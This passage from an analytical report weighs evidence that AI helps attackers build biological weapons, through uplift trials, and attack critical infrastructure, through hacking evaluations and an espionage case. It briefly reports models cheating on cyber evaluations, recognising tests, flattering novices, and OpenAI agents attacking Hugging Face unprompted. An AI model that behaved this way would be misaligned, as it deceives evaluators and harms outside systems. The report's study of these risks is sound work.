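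The best documented of the six explanations is that the warnings did not depend on human-level AI, because *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave its reason for leaving that prospect outside its main scope. The paper reported a survey in which most AI researchers thought machines would more likely than not surpass people at every task within fifty years, but it predicted that AI would matter in many security problems "well before" then. The drug-design run was a good example, since Ekins and Urbina had used a 2015 Mac. An analyst who thought superhuman machines were a fantasy could accept all of this.

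Amodei's warning rested on a stronger assumption, that AI would improve dramatically at science within three years. Many people in 2023 would have found that nearly as hard to believe as superhuman AI. Blumenthal took the warning seriously, but he treated a forecast of misuse as a forecast of superhuman AI. He told the witnesses that superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away", and said they had described it in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals.

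The fear also had broad political appeal, because no party or government wants terrorists to have a plague. Reuters' report of the hearing, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, shows how easily the theme crossed party lines, and Bessent's talks with China later showed that it appealed to rivals abroad. The hearing was less focused than the headline suggests. In the first round of questions, two Democrats and two Republicans asked about election disinformation, Google's stake in Anthropic, telephone scams, privacy and country-music playlists, and none asked about biological weapons. Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley had already agreed on a different issue, a bill to let people sue AI companies. The one point of agreement with China that Blumenthal mentioned in his opening statement was that AI should not govern the use of nuclear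 weapons, which is a concern about human control.

### Did advocates choose the theme because it was respectable?

Some people suspect that the emphasis on misuse was tactical. Toner suspects that many advocates of restricting AI fear that talk of an AI takeover sounds "wacky", while stopping hackers and bioterrorists "sounds more respectable", so they use misuse as a "fig leaf" for what worries them more. She bases this on her own conversations, in which people who argue from misuse often turn out, when pressed, to be at least as worried about takeover. Whether funders with the same worry drew arms-control groups into the subject is a separate question.

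Amodei, by contrast, explained his choice of emphasis to the Senate. He wrote that long-term risks are hard to tackle through policy, so it might be better to work on them "indirectly", by dealing first with nearer dangers that would "serve as practice". He did not hide his concern about the long-term risks. In the same testimony he said that a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten humanity, and that he had signed a public statement to that effect with the heads of other AI companies. Anthropic had also trained its model to refuse more biological requests after its study, which it would have had little reason to do if its concern about biology were only a pretext.

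The senators did not penalize witnesses who spoke more frankly, either. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, warned them about "loss of control of superhuman AIs". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that most of his work over the past decade had been on how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Blumenthal had opened the session by saying that his constituents were gripped by the image of an intelligent device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and he took Amodei's warning about biology as part of the same concern.

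## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon: the trials

Soice and colleagues could not tell in 2023 how much the chatbots had helped their students, because their study had no comparison group that spent the same hour with only a search engine. Since January 2024 several teams have run experiments that include such a group, and their results are the best public evidence on whether AI can supply the skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Volunteers in the largest laboratory trial got much less help from AI than most experts had forecast, but they used models from mid-2025, which the AI companies have since replaced several times.

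### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial follows the same plan as a trial of a new drug. Researchers recruit volunteers, often beginners, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet but no AI, while the other group can use the internet and one or more AI models. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Ideally, the assessors don't know which group a piece of work came from. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, though in small groups chance can still put more of the able people on one side.

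Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a proxy, a safer task that calls for some of the same skills. It may be a written attack plan graded by experts, a set of hard exam questions about viruses, or laboratory work on a harmless organism. Every proxy leaves something out. A good plan does not show that its writer could carry it out, and a volunteer who succeeds in a well-stocked laboratory has not had to equip one in secret. Researchers must also decide whether volunteers use the public version of a model, which refuses some requests, or a version without those protections. Results from the unprotected version are more relevant if attackers can bypass a company's protections or remove them from an open-weight model.

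### Written plans in January 2024

In a RAND study, *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams play hostile non-state actors planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The 36 participants included experts, students and beginners. Teams with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly better, but chance could explain both differences. Plans made with and without a model had major flaws. The models were public versions, and their refusals hindered the participants.

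OpenAI published a similar study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, in a research version with weaker restrictions. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on a ten-point scale for accuracy, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) and said it was too small to be conclusive.

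The two studies were too small to prove that AI made no difference, though many readers took them that way. With about 25 people in each group being compared, only a large gain would have stood out from the ordinary differences between people. The studies do count against the strongest claims of 2023, since models of that generation clearly did not turn beginners into competent planners. There is also a hint in OpenAI's figures that trained people gain more than beginners, which matters for deciding whom to worry about.

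### Models overtake the experts on paper

In spring 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, wrote the test to measure practical knowledge. Its questions describe experiments that have gone wrong and ask what to do about them. The result undermined an argument that companies could make until then, that a model which knew less biology than an expert was unlikely to be dangerous.

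Jasper Götting, one of the test's developers, was shocked that a model could do this without having worked in a laboratory. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they cannot remember so many separate facts without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, part of what sceptics call tacit knowledge is a very large amount of ordinary knowledge that a model can have. The test does not measure the part that depends on manual and visual skill.

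Anthropic also ran trials with people. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, partly because beginners who used the model in an internal trial did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. A company may sensibly tighten its safeguards on such limited evidence, since waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. But it is still weak evidence of how much the model helped, and it concerns only written plans.

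### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Very few studies had tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. One that did, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with about ten beginners. It defined real uplift as raising an untrained person's skill until they can competently perform a complex technical task. The pilot was far too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

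*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial fifteen times that size. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 volunteers had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were probably better prepared than a typical recruit to a terrorist group. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. All the volunteers had first taken a four-hour course in using AI.

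The volunteers then worked for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus cannot multiply by itself and is safe to study. Staff told the volunteers what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before scoring, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

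Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
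| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. A trial that makes many comparisons will sometimes produce a large difference by luck, but when Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

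Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

### Why a modest effect is still possible

Only nine volunteers in the trial completed the core tasks, so luck with one or two of them could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of about 19% in the control group and 40% in the AI group. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Under either assumption, 75 people in each group would probably have been enough to detect the difference.

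So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The main result is therefore compatible with AI having made no difference, somewhat lowered the success rate or nearly doubled it.

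The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. They chose this analysis after seeing how few volunteers had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the test they had fixed beforehand. The model's best estimate is that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% chance that it is above 1, meaning that AI helps. A modest benefit is more likely than not, but it hasn't been established. A very large benefit is unlikely for people like these volunteers using these AI systems.

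How alarming a 1.4-fold gain is depends on whether it compounds from step to step. If an attack took five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise nearly sixfold. The volunteers' results don't show this compounding. The model's estimate of the gain for the three core tasks together is 1.32, whereas three independent gains of 1.42 would have given 2.9. One reason is that AI did little or nothing to improve success at assembling DNA, which fits the sceptics' view that AI helps with only some steps.

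Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, among the trial's funders. These companies might prefer a reassuring answer, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main test before the work began. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, the scholar who had argued that the synthesis of poliovirus depended on skills built up over years.

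One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, said the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He is unsure whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps in the real world. Volunteers may be slow to learn how to use AI well (40% of those who had it never showed it a photograph of their work), and other people may later build better tools on top of the same models. The trial also left out steps an attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody knows whether AI helps more or less with those.

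### The same models at a screen

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested beginners on computer-based problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

With AI, the beginners answered correctly a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4, which is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners with AI scored 28%, those without it 5%, and expert virologists 22%. The beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only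 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

This study and the laboratory trial offered many of the same models, including o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists. Hong's volunteers therefore had access to o3 for all eight weeks, yet they finished the core tasks no more often than the control group. The difference between the two trials' results must come mostly from the tasks and the people, and it shows that a high exam score is a poor predictor of success in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, since nobody in their study did any laboratory work.

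AI on its own often scored higher than beginners using it, so people sometimes overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. On one long virology task, where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, AI brought no benefit, which suggests that much of its value lay in finding the right information. Participants were also badly overconfident. When those with AI were completely certain of an answer, they were right less than half the time. An attacker with the same habits would waste a lot of effort. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the companies' safeguards.

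### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

AI may have helped so little in the laboratory, despite its knowledge, because the volunteers lacked hands-on skill or because its advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often made mistakes about which materials to use when assembling DNA. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the advice was frequently incorrect.

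Choosing the right pieces of DNA seems to have been harder than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 77 people in the group succeeded, so the failures seemed to come from the manual work. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 were doing something that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with the roughly 21% implied by the earlier count.

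This correction is useful, but it doesn't settle why AI failed to give its users an advantage. The people who chose correctly may have been abler or more careful than the rest, in which case the 41% overstates how well the average beginner would do the lab work. The recount also covers only the group with AI. People without AI had to make the same choice and succeeded about equally often. Bad advice may therefore explain why AI did not put its users ahead, but not why the task was so hard for everyone.

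Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But they based this on the models' advice, not on a new laboratory trial with beginners. In the original trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so better advice may not lead directly to better results.

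### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Critics of "de-skilling", the claim that technology steadily removes the need for skill, hold that written help cannot replace experience. Their best evidence is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of the Soviet anthrax factory. The most direct reply came from RAND, which also published the 2024 study that sceptics favour. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon takes skills nobody can put into words. They pointed to the Norwegian extremist who, without formal training, made his own explosives before his 2011 attacks, and to how thoroughly scientists already document the making of viruses. They concluded that models available in 2024 could accurately guide a user through the construction of a known virus, and called for benchmarks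 that cover every step an attacker would need.

The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it seems because making explosives is chemistry, and Danzig concluded from the Aum case that chemists can follow a recipe while work with living organisms takes practice. The later evidence also weakens one part of Brent and McKelvey's argument. If mid-2025 models often misled beginners about a simplified task, it is hard to believe that 2024 models could reliably guide them through a harder one, even if those models gave good answers to experts who knew what to ask. But the recount of the notebooks supports their broader point that analysts have been too quick to blame every failure on missing hand skills.

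In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak divide tacit knowledge into skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a teacher and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, learning to adapt one to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of students and hobbyists already have.

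Hong's results partly support them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells with no teacher, which surprised the researchers, who had expected that task to require a mentor. But only about one in fifteen of that group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. More time might have raised that figure a lot. Most students who learn these skills also have teachers, which an attacker working in secret might lack.

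Much depends on what an attacker would have to do. Jia and colleagues consider one person or a few people, who would need far less than the state programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. Outsiders can't easily judge whether such a simple route exists, because a description detailed enough to convince them would also help attackers.

Neither side can assume that a lack of skill has kept attacks rare. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Most people with the skill apparently do not want to use it that way, so AI would add to the danger mainly by helping the few who have the intent but lack the skill.

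### Newer models and trained users

The evidence about models released since the laboratory trial comes mostly from company tests on paper. Google reported an exercise with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and Anthropic reported one with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In both, experts tried to get the model to help plan biological attacks. The models generally sped up experts but confused beginners, because they flattered them, left out detail and judged strategy poorly. Another test asked whether models could design DNA orders that would slip past a supplier's checks and still work when assembled. Each model could do one or the other, but none reliably did both. Anthropic said it was "not sure" how uplift in such tests carries over to the real world. Models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, so their answers may not reflect what they would do for a real user.

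Later in 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people who had doctoral-level training in biology. Those who could use the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. That gap is much larger than the one OpenAI found among experts in 2024, although the scoring differs too much for an exact comparison. Even the best plan was not fully workable. The British government's AI Security Institute had reported in 2025 that leading models gave better advice on failed experiments than people with doctorates, and could design workable laboratory procedures when given search and software tools.

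Good laboratory evidence will probably keep lagging behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while Hong's volunteers were working, and the trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. It attributes the shortage of such trials mainly to a lack of people who can organise them, and recommends running one about every six months. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with newer models as future work.

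Trained people are a larger gap in the evidence, because every published laboratory trial has used beginners. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about a disgruntled virologist with AI than about a complete beginner. Graham and Talent gave Congress a similar warning in 2008. The paper tests suggest that trained people also gain more from AI than beginners do. METR's researcher expects trials with experts to be much harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research. He thinks work on designing these trials should begin now.

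## AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

Cyberattack became the second kind of AI catastrophe that security officials took seriously, partly because AI's ability to hack is easy to measure. Researchers can build a computer network, set a model to break into it and record how far it gets, whereas laboratory trials of AI in biology are slow and depend on volunteers. Officials already worried about hacking, and they gradually accepted that AI could make it catastrophic.

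Attackers had already disrupted power and fuel supplies without AI. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In May 2021 a criminal gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Governments also had agencies to deal with such attacks, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, founded in 2016, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, founded in 2018, and their staff saw an AI-run attack as a faster version of something they already handled.

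The argument that AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure could cause a catastrophe has four steps. An attacker uses AI to find software flaws, combines them to take over a network, moves from there to the systems that run physical equipment, and causes large-scale harm. By late 2026, the public evidence was strong for finding flaws and fairly strong for intrusions into poorly defended networks. The evidence for reaching physical equipment came mainly from one simulation, and large-scale harm was supported only by argument.

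### Finding flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let outsiders do things the makers never intended. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day if the makers don't yet know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. Finding a serious one used to require scarce, expensive experts.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, most of which maintain important software. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of that total, but they did check part of a separate search in which Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the reported flaws that the model had rated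 high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved the rating. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

### Chaining flaws into an intrusion

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from a first foothold to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished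 in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3.

The simulated network is an easier target than most high-value real networks. The testers planted weaknesses in it and gave the model access at the start, nobody defended it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

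AISI also measures progress by the length of hacking task a model can handle. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained problems, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by almost 6. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate implied, and AISI does not know whether they began a new trend or were a single jump.

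These figures are rough. Only six of the problems would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits how much computing a model may use on each problem, which makes the scores too low. Cheating may make some scores too high, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

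The best public evidence from outside a test comes from a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company caught hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got into a few of their targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

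People still chose the targets, built the system that directed the model, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. A state-sponsored group would probably have managed some of these break-ins anyway, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves skilled hackers labour than that it enables beginners to hack. Anthropic went further, saying less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks. Anthropic is the only source for most of the facts and also sells AI for defence, though a company has little to gain from announcing that spies used its product.

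The spies were after information, and Anthropic reported no physical damage.

### Reaching physical equipment

Power stations and waterworks use special computers, called operational technology, to open valves and switch circuits. Engineers often separate these from office computers. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid reached its operational technology, but as far as Colonial Pipeline could tell, the criminals who attacked it in 2021 never reached its own.

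Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos failed it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. In May the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, again with nobody defending the network.

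Because plants differ, an intruder who reaches the controls of a water works has to know what that particular equipment does and how to make it fail in a way the staff can't quickly reverse. This is the closest equivalent in cyberattack to the tacit knowledge that biologists argue about, and it may partly explain why so few hackers have caused physical damage. A hostile state, however, can spend years acquiring it. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had established themselves in the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. AI companies also count help with this step as dangerous. OpenAI's late 2025 explanation of its "High" level of cyber capability included models that could meaningfully assist with industrial intrusions "aimed at real-world effects".

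### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two warning levels, High and the more serious Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

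OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. In tests led by human experts, Astra had broken through the protections of a hardened browser to control the computer underneath, and had taken over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

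Outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices. Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the most difficult group. Irregular thought that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on hardened targets. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently, and it is unclear how much OpenAI's experts helped the model in the tests they led.

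OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid the label, which brought a delay and limits on what customers could do, but the label also advertises the product's power. OpenAI released Astra two days after naming the level, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), but at first reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Because a patient attacker can keep trying, the company also monitors use and applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky. Its safeguards must also cover a model that attacks without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

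### A head start for defenders

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software, and whoever finds one first decides whether to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for this reason. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's launch announcement, promised defenders a "head start". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

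The Federation of American Scientists recommends much the same policy for AI in general, delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers while helping defenders use AI. In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nouri (2025) had already argued that export controls and company safeguards could not keep up with a technology so cheap to copy. He wanted the US government to fund AI built for defence, such as a model that learns how a power grid normally behaves and raises an alarm when something changes.

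AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos, an open-weight model of similar ability would be available between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that inference because Mythos was an unusually large jump, so open-weight models may take longer to match it. Once a developer releases the weights of such a model, it can't withdraw them. The model may also be cheap to run. One run through the 32-step network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models of late 2025 and early 2026, and an estimated $46 or $1.19 with the two open-weight models that AISI tested.

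Defenders also have to use the time well. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. The company said that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. A fix helps a hospital or water company only once someone installs it, and operators of old industrial equipment often delay updates because installing them can interrupt service.

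Most of the named partners are large American companies. Small utilities and local governments, which Nouri thought would need special help, benefit mainly when a supplier fixes software they use. The US government gave its own help to the biggest banks, and in June 2026 it turned to export controls for two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt". It noted that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of disinformation and spam, and that society had since adjusted to much stronger models. The comparison is a fair warning about marketing, but the case for caution is stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2 because a government institute tested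 Mythos and confirmed much of the ability that worried Anthropic.

### The poor record of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In October 2012 US defense secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Others had used similar phrases since the early 1990s. No such attack has happened. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) that every known cyberattack was a form of sabotage, espionage or subversion and that none had killed anyone.

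Researchers have since linked some deaths to cyberattacks, but nothing close to mass death. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 hospital patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate, with no confirmed deaths.

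Sceptics can point to several reasons for this record. Utilities keep staff who can operate equipment by hand, and in Ukraine in 2015 crews drove out to the substations and switched the power back on. States that could do great damage fear retaliation, and criminals want payment. Terrorists may want mass deaths, but guns and bombs have worked better for them, which fits Cronin's finding that they choose simple, reliable weapons.

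In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They want analysts to write and refine detailed catastrophe scenarios before anyone attaches numbers to them. This is good advice about method, but it does not show that a worse attack is coming, because the warning against relying only on past experience applies to any imagined disaster. Someone who expects worse attacks than in the past still has to explain what would cause the change.

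The usual explanation of the danger is that AI would let attackers hit more sites at once, a number now limited by the shortage of skilled hackers. An example with invented numbers shows why this might matter. Suppose repair crews can restore ten sites a day and hospitals have enough fuel for four days of emergency power. After an attack on 40 sites, the crews finish just before the fuel runs out. After an attack on 300 sites, they need 30 days, and 260 sites are still without power when the fuel is gone. Deaths stay near zero up to about 40 sites and then rise steeply, so a long history of small attacks without deaths is weak evidence about the effects of a large one.

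In the same example, if one break-in attempt in ten succeeds, hitting 300 sites takes about 3,000 attempts, and the attacker must keep every foothold secret until the attack begins. Sites use different equipment, so a method that works at one may fail at the next. AI might make 3,000 attempts feasible, but each attempt could be noticed, and Anthropic detected a campaign against only thirty targets.

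An attacker could avoid some of this work by striking a product that many organisations share. The effect might resemble an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Most of them recovered within days. Both sides can cite the accident, because it shows that many services can fail together and that societies have got through such a failure.

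The strength of the sceptics' case depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If very large economic damage is enough, NotPetya came fairly close without AI. If a catastrophe must involve mass deaths, an attacker would have to keep essential services down for a long time in many places at once, which nobody has done.

### How a first attack might come about

In a "pre-mortem", planners imagine that a project has failed and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026) applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Harvard's Belfer Center, which researches international security, published the study on 15 October. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later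 events could prove wrong.

Predictions of that kind avoid one weakness of the 2008 commission on weapons of mass destruction, whose forecast left room for argument about what counted as "use" of a weapon. But the nine predictions concern how the first attack may happen, not how likely it is, and nobody can score them fully until one occurs. Casper and colleagues begin by observing that AI companies and the British and American testing institutes now treat a major attack as a credible concern. This is good evidence of what those institutions believe, and their concerns now include cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical attacks.

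Other terrorism specialists expect something less dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as CBRN weapons and to hire experts on terrorism. It also warned them that a major AI-enabled attack could bring the heavy-handed regulation they want to avoid. If these writers are right, the first serious case may be an attack with a bomb or a gun that AI helped prepare.

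### Compared with biology

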